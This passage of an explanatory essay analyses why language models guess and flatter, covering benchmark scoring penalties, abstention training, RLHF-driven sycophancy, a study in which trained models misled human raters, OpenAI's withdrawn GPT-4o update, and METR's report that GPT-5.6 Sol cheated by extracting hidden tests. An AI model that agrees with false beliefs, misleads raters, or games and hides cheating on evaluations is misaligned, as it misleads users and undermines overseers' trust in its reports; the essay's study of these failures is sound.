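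Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine reward a guess over "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an abstention may get a lower grade than a fair answer with an invented detail. Web search doesn't change the incentive, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search turns up nothing.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show the effect on rankings. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a grading scheme that puts questions a model did not attempt in a separate category. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy alone, but if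 a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

Benchmarks affect models because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and which model to release. Chris Hay, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, says training can also encourage guessing more directly, because reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to abstain. Both explanations are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much each contributes to guessing in current models.

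### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) If a model's confidence is 0.6, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

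| Threshold *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 60% confidence | Expected score of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Indian engineering entrance exams do, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can adapt to it as a student does. They also want to change the well-known benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, since few developers would try to score well on those.

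In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With no penalty stated, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and right ones from 71% to 61%.

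Leaving out GPT-5's answers when two of them disagreed removed about four wrong answers for every right one. The model's output therefore contains some information for telling its right answers from its wrong ones that a single answer does not show.

On an accuracy benchmark, all four models would get lower scores with the safeguard. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty from 0 to 9, though at 0 it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Merely stating a penalty also made the models abstain more often, and at a penalty of 1 it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have beaten them.

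### Measured and unmeasured tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in jobs where an agent divides his effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. If time spent on one task leaves less for another, paying more for performance on the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on whatever the tests leave out. Their employer may then do better to pay a flat salary, even if it can measure test scores perfectly.

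Giving right answers and abstaining when unsure are two tasks of this kind, and an accuracy score measures only the first. Ayhan Sebin, an executive quoted by IBM, compares benchmarks to the performance targets companies set for staff. Here, the developer is the main party responding to the target. The pressure is also more direct than it is for teachers, because every abstention gives up the points a guess could have earned, while a good lesson outside the syllabus might not hurt anyone's test score.

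Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is to weaken incentives for the measured task, which would require developers to care less about accuracy scores while their competitors publish theirs. Kalai and colleagues propose also measuring the neglected task, admitting uncertainty, which would require less restraint from any one company.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, has built a benchmark along these lines. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes it as a measure of both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it should. The benchmark has about 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The overall result is scaled to between −100 and 100.

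Only four of 40 models scored above zero soon after the launch in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. Artificial Analysis reported that the best score rose to 33 in spring 2026 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 44 by September. One would expect this rise if developers respond to a penalty, but models also acquired more knowledge over the same period, and the scores alone can't separate the two causes.

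In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Based on the published figures, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and leaves about 37% unanswered or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong, and leaves about 10% unanswered or partly answered. A user who chooses Gemini, the more cautious of the two, therefore gets about nine fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones.

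Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 69%, although it is wrong on only 22% of the questions. A model can also have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. The lowest rate in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and the lowest in October was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it can have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly, and it left roughly half or more without a full answer.

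Error rates depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. Newer models may well do better. For someone asking about a court decision, a test that includes legal cases and follow-up questions is probably more relevant than a quiz with one-line answers.

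### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with every score multiplied by 1 − *t*. With *t* at 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. According to the paper, such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

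Training with a fixed penalty for errors produces a fixed degree of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that work this way. TruthRL deducts 1 point for an error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at one half, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method, RLEC, is meant to let a single model follow different confidence targets, and its experiments suggest that the model largely keeps its general abilities. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) bases the reward on how closely a model's sampled answers agree in meaning. This method depends on agreement indicating correctness, but a model can make the same mistake in every sample.

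Another approach is to have the model state its confidence along with its answer and to reward it for doing so honestly. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she believes. A penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) is not proper, because it encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if she states 60%, but only 0.4 if she states 100%.

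The Brier score squares the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely loses 0.24 on average if she states 60% and 0.4 if she states 100%, and no figure does better than 60%. The log score, the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is also proper, meaning that she does best on average by stating the probability she believes.

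A proper scoring rule is a poor reward by itself when the model also chooses the answer, because the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Something close to this happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Training on the Brier score alone reduced the model's accuracy from 31% to 0.6%, and training on the log score alone reduced it to 0.1%.

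If a model states its true chance *p* of being right, its expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero whether the answer is certain to be wrong or certain to be right. Adding a point for a right answer removes this loophole. The model's expected score is then *p* minus the expected loss, or *p*². Since this grows with *p*, the model does best by giving the most likely answer and stating its probability honestly.

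In the experiment, the version of the Brier reward that includes this point raised accuracy to 66% and cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 53 percentage points to 7. A related reward based on the log score reached 72% accuracy and a gap of 6 points. Rewarding only correctness produced 44% accuracy and a gap of 46 points. The lower accuracy is odd, since this reward targets accuracy alone, and details of the training set-up may be partly responsible. The large gap is easier to understand, since a reward that ignores stated confidence gives the model no incentive to report it accurately.

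The combined Brier reward in effect averages a model's score over all possible confidence thresholds. Suppose a model scores 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", and answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds *t*. If *t* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the model's average score is exactly half the combined reward. Training on the combined reward therefore prepares a model for users with many different thresholds, rather than for the single threshold implied by a fixed penalty.

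### Different stakes, and users who want an answer

Different users need different thresholds. If a right answer does a user *G* of good and a wrong one does her *H* of harm, an answer is worth having when its chance of being right exceeds *H*/(*G* + *H*). If the shop owner just wants leads to look up, and a good lead saves her two hours while a bad one wastes ten minutes, her threshold is 10/130, or about 8%. If she plans to copy the decision straight into a court filing, and a false one would do nine times as much harm as a real one would do good, her threshold is 90%.

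If the models on Artificial Analysis's list behaved as they did on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 would serve users better than Gemini 4 Carbon at thresholds below about 35%, and Carbon would serve them better above that. A ranking with a penalty of 1 puts Carbon ahead for all users, whatever their threshold.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the context. Inventing an expansion of an acronym, for instance, does less harm than inventing a weight limit for an elevator. A test can solve this by stating the penalty in the question, but they concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model would have to infer the stakes from the request, and tests with stated penalties do not measure whether it can. Sorting responses into three categories also leaves out much of what a careful adviser does. "I think there was a decision like this,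 but check the name" is neither an abstention nor a plain answer, and it might be the most useful reply the shop owner could get.

Customers may not want a model that abstains. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, told IBM that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything would not be very useful. No developer proposes going that far, but Gemini 4 Carbon's 37% abstention rate might already annoy many customers. Customers notice an abstention at once but may never discover an error, so a developer that replaces errors with abstentions can make its product seem worse to many users even though it makes fewer mistakes.

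If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to guess. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of an AI company, told Axios (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*) that developers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Some of that optimisation uses people's ratings of answers, and a rater who can't tell that a confident answer is wrong has little reason to prefer "I don't know".

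## Training on human approval

Developers collect human ratings of model answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a learned prediction of what raters prefer. RLHF lets developers train for qualities such as tact or clarity, which nobody knows how to express as a formula.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

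Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer the model writes during training, so the developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick.

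The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. In the most common version, named after Bradley and Terry, the chance that a rater prefers the first of two answers depends only on *d*, the first answer's reward minus the second's. The chance is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *e* is about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the first answer's reward is higher by 0.5, its chance is 62%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

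The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards. With nothing to restrain it, this training would push the model toward whatever the reward model scores highest, including strange text that no rater ever judged. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average reward − (1/*β*) × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over the answers *y* that the trained model writes, where *π* is the trained model's probability for an answer and *π*₀ is the starting model's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same. The strength parameter *β* sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given increase in KL.

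This objective has an exact solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses as the basis for its analysis. In the optimal model, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, RLHF only changes how often the model gives the kinds of answer that the starting model already produces. Real training only approximates the solution, and real reward models learn from a limited number of choices.

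### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Suppose a developer has raters compare two answers to the shop owner's question about the water damage. Correctness depends on whether the court decision exists and supports her claim, which a lawyer could check in an afternoon. Approval is the rater's choice between the answers after a few minutes. Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of that choice, based on other raters' choices between other answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes these three quantities because training directly raises predicted approval, while correctness and actual approval improve only to the extent that they correlate with it.

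People can see that something went wrong when predicted approval rises but their actual approval doesn't. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model trained on an automatic score that ended up writing barely readable summaries, which any reader could reject. The problem is harder to notice when approval rises but correctness doesn't, because the people who might notice are the ones the answers have fooled. They include developers who spot-check a few answers to see whether training has worked.

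### How agreement grows in training

Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when that belief is wrong, is a likely place for approval and correctness to separate. Shapira and colleagues derive when RLHF makes it more common. Their result covers any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. Let *g* be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Training then changes the behaviour's frequency by

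Cov(*g*, exp(*βr*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the average of exp(*βr*) and both the average and the covariance are over the starting model's answers. A behaviour therefore grows exactly when, among the answers the model would have written anyway, it goes together with a higher exponentiated reward.

Suppose a shop owner wrongly believes that her landlord must pay for any water damage, whatever the lease says. The starting model agrees with her in 30% of its answers and corrects her in 70%. Agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting her earns 0.5, and *β* is 2. The weight of the agreeing answers becomes 0.3 × exp(2), or about 2.22, and the weight of the corrections becomes 0.7 × exp(1), or about 1.90. The trained model therefore agrees with her in 2.22/(2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%, of its answers.

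The reward gap of 0.5 in this example corresponds to raters who prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. This mild preference nearly doubles the rate of agreement. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps agreement from rising above 54%. A model that always agreed would receive the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of about 0.60, leaving it with a lower total than the untrained model. With *β* at 6, the same raters and starting model would produce agreement in about 90% of answers.

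The effect also depends on the starting rate. If the model had agreed with her only 1% of the time, training at the original strength would have raised agreement to less than 3%. Shapira and colleagues infer that this mechanism has almost nothing to amplify when the model is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes. By the same reasoning, sycophancy should be greatest on subjects where the model was unsure before the training, which are often the ones where the user most needs a correction.

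Training can increase agreement even when agreeing answers earn less on average than corrections, because the exponential gives extra weight to very high rewards. Suppose that every correction still earns 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is warm and well argued, earns 2. Agreeing answers now earn only 0.2 on average. Weak training, with *β* at 0.5, lowers agreement from 30% to 28%. With *β* at 2, agreement rises to 50%, mostly because the model writes many more of the warm, well-argued agreeing answers. A developer who tested this reward model only at low strength would conclude that it discourages sycophancy.

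### Why raters would reward agreement

The reward model learns from people's choices how much more or less to reward agreeing with the user than correcting them. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training is weak and the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, sycophancy grows if the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correction are above zero. Raters can lean toward agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose an exceptionally good correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, so correcting the user earns more reward on average.

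A rater may know that a belief is false and still prefer an answer that agrees with it, because agreement seems kinder. Or she may hold the false belief herself, so the answer looks right to her. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. They do not test the conjecture, but it is relevant to any product that asks its own users for a thumbs-up.

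Their experiments measure how often existing reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. The questions come from collections with known answers, and each includes either a hint of the user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorse the mistake and 64 that correct it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average reward.

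On the other 60–70%, the reward models favoured the correction, so these results do not imply that RLHF makes models more sycophantic on every question. To check this, Shapira and colleagues had a model write *N* answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-*N*. As *N* grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before. However, they got their 128 answers by instructing a model to agree or to correct, and those answers may differ from what it would write without those instructions.

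They also propose a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount *λ* from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The right amount is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that is negative,

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) over the starting model's agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the example of the water damage, *λ* comes to 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and returns the rate to 30%. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep most of what RLHF taught.

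The penalty does nothing about the original 30%. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement during training, and a model trained to score well may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for instance by selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* selection by subtracting a similar signal.

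### Raters who don't recognise their own choices

Training on human approval assumes that raters have preferences for the reward model to learn. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested that assumption with a method from psychology. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a separate page. On four of those pages, each person saw the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected. One participant had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

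This result suggests that many of these choices are weakly held. Wu's participants also agreed with the existing labels in the data set only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Nobody swaps answers in a real rating job, and a person can make a sensible choice between two unfamiliar paragraphs without remembering a minute later which one it was.

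Wu then trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it ranked the two answers as the data did, by less than one percentage point. The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller of two reward models, and when 33% were wrong for the larger. Errors in close calls, where raters are probably least sure, did by far the most damage.

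Random errors push the rewards of different answers closer together without favouring any particular kind of answer, so they can't produce sycophancy alone. But they do give shallow cues more influence. As Wu added errors, the scores depended increasingly on an answer's length. With half the labels swapped, which makes them pure noise, picking the best-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. The reward model's scores still rose with the number of candidates, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer who watched only those scores.

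### An experiment in which approval rose and correctness did not

Wen and colleagues ran an experiment with human participants to test whether RLHF can teach a model to fool people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

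They recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering for the first task and 10 students who knew the programming language for the second. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

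For the question task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments from that task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. There was no large collection of human judgments for the programming task, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. Their raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, and this reward matched the raters' verdicts nearly as well as the raters matched each other.

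| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

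Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Raters approved more answers because they approved more wrong ones, and in the first setting their judgments were less accurate than chance. They had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and tested them a little more.

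Raters' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often defended wrong answers clumsily, and in one case it argued for one option and then endorsed the other. After RLHF, it defended wrong answers with consistent arguments, backed by quotations from the passage or invented statistics. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a rater tried, but after RLHF many passed every test the raters wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely on those tests.

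### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this experiment and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The passages for the question task average about 5,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, but the training code cut them off after 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that some 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored arguments about the passage without receiving any of it.

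A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model couldn't identify a correct answer, so it can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same option about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, and then argued for it.

They next repaired the set-up for one of the three settings, the question task with the general reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the whole passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not take in so much text. They also had the language model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training as the reward rose. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

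Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. However, when they put both faults back while keeping the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or of instructions must therefore explain part of the difference from the original result, but they lacked the computing time to find out which. They also did not repeat the study with human raters.

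The original authors replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate real raters, who can't read a long article for every answer they judge. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception, or rewarded it for deceiving people. They added that developers who can't afford to train on full-length texts commonly shorten them.

The reply's argument about intent is stronger than its argument about realism. The people in the study had the passage and three minutes to consult it, so a reward model without the passage had less information than the raters it was meant to represent. The raters' limited time also doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't read the story. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the published paper, which describes its training as standard, mentions none of this.

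The human study still shows that people approved many more wrong answers after this training than before it. The training resembles a situation users do encounter, in which the model lacks the document that would settle the question and the raters don't read it either. If a developer trained a model on questions like the shop owner's without giving it or the raters any court judgments to read, answers that claim to have found a case could be approved for their style alone. The results provide little evidence about training in which the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it.

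The re-examination shows that accuracy can rise substantially along with reward in such a setting, but it leaves open whether the remaining errors become more convincing. The repaired model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has shown those wrong answers to raters. A user could benefit from the model making fewer mistakes, yet find each one harder to catch.

The evidence from programming has held up better, mainly because fewer people have tested it. Chandna and colleagues found that the set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. They did not retrain that model. About two-thirds of the descriptions were intact, so the case against this result is weaker than the one against the question task.

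### Ratings from the users themselves

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The company used the word more broadly than the definition above. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

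OpenAI combines several rewards when it trains a model, including ones for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For a GPT‑4o update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

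Testing before release could have caught the problem, since some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, the results of its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

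That trial with users was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to the training. Whenever users reward agreement, training a model on their ratings makes it more agreeable, and the change looks like an improvement in a trial scored on those ratings. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by other criteria.

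The episode fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do. It isn't a clean test, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the users' ratings. Even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence from Wen's experiment, accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, though they treat this as a different matter from training on the judgments of hired raters.

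In response, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The promised change is a step toward what Immorlica and colleagues suggest, but it would help little when an answer is a credence good, as the shop owner's may be.

### Models as raters

A developer can avoid some human biases by having another language model compare the answers. Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback based on explicit rules or on a model's judgment. But a model acting as judge can be sycophantic too. Wu tested fifteen models as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. In one version of the test, the experimenter then calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected. Nine of the models corrected this mistake nearly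 every time, while the other six accepted it in between 4% and 33% of cases.

In another version, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but put explicit social pressure on the model to abandon it. Of the thirteen models whose results Wu could use, the median one gave way 91% of the time, even though these models could tell what they had chosen.

The models were choosing between answers of debatable quality, where changing one's mind can be reasonable, so the figure may overstate how readily they would abandon a factual claim. Most of the fifteen models were also small or already behind the leading ones when the study appeared in March 2026. The calm version is probably a better guide to how a model would judge answers in automated training, since nobody argues with the judge there.

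The version with pressure is closer to what happens in a user's conversation. A user who doubts an answer may ask "Are you sure?" and take it as a sign that the answer was wrong if the model backs down. Suppose a model backs down from 95% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If 80% of its answers were right initially, about 79% of the ones it backs down from were also right. The user has learned almost nothing, and the apology that comes with the reversal may well persuade her to drop a correct answer.

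### Rewards from automatic tests

For some tasks, a developer can replace a rater's opinion with an automatic check, such as running a program against tests with known results or using a proof checker on a formal proof. Agreement and a confident tone then don't increase the model's reward. When Wen and colleagues trained their models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

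A reward based on tests is only as good as the tests. In the programming experiment, the model that learned to pass two simple tests got better at passing simple tests in general, including ones that raters wrote later and that were absent from its training. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed every test its rater tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program. Shapira and colleagues describe a biased reward in such a setting as a failure to specify the task, since a correct test would distinguish good results from bad ones. The contract is again incomplete, with gaps in the list of tests instead of in a rater's attention.

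A sufficiently capable model can also cheat on the test itself. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In its June report, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested under the same set-up.

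METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheating attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as it usually does, the horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks then have no data.

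METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the work honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions because of their review.

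The report doesn't establish what caused this behaviour. Training on automatic tests would reward such tricks whenever they worked, but METR examined the finished model, not its training, and notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A user who asks for a working program won't necessarily face the same behaviour, since she usually has no hidden tests to steal. Her risk is closer to the one in Wen's experiment, that the program does well on the cases she thinks of trying but may fail on others.

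Penalising detected cheating in training rewards a model equally for not cheating and for not getting caught. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and by OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's intermediate reasoning, which gives the model less incentive to disguise that reasoning. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, because outside testers who see only the finished model could not tell whether it had stopped cheating or had learned to hide it.

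## When checking an answer is worth its cost

A developer can spread the expense of testing a model over millions of users, but the shop owner has a single answer to check and must use her own time or money to do it. She can look up the court decision and read it, pay a lawyer to read it, or reject the landlord's offer without checking.

Suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being wrong, a check has a chance *d* of finding the error if there is one, and acting on a wrong answer loses her *L*. A check that costs *c* is then worth making when

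*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

The right-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents. Suppose a wrong answer would lose her $2,000, and a check costs $50 and finds 80% of errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, the check prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $160, which is more than $50, so she checks. The check misses a fifth of the errors, so she still acts on a wrong answer 2% of the time. Her expected cost is $50 for the check plus $40 for missed errors, or $90.

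If she switches to a model that is right 97.5% of the time, the same check prevents an average loss of only $40, so she stops checking and acts on every wrong answer, or 2.5% of all answers. The new model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the old one, but she acts on more mistakes than before. She is still better off, because her expected cost falls to $50.

| Model's reliability | Average loss a check prevents | Does she check? | Wrong answers she acts on | Her expected cost |
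|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $160 | Yes | 2% | $90 |
| 96% | $64 | Yes | 0.8% | $66 |
| 97.5% | $40 | No | 2.5% | $50 |
| 99% | $16 | No | 1% | $20 |

The user stops checking once the model is about 96.9% reliable. The share of cases in which she acts on an error then rises from about 0.6% to about 3.1%, and it doesn't fall back to 0.6% until the model is about 99.4% reliable. Axios warns that people might stop checking facts altogether if AI is accurate often enough, but by this arithmetic some of them would be right to stop.

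The rule omits the loss from checks that reject good answers, which should count as a cost of checking. It also requires her to know roughly how reliable the model is. If she mistakes the 90% model for the 97.5% one, she skips a check worth $160 and her expected cost is $200.

### When other people bear part of the loss

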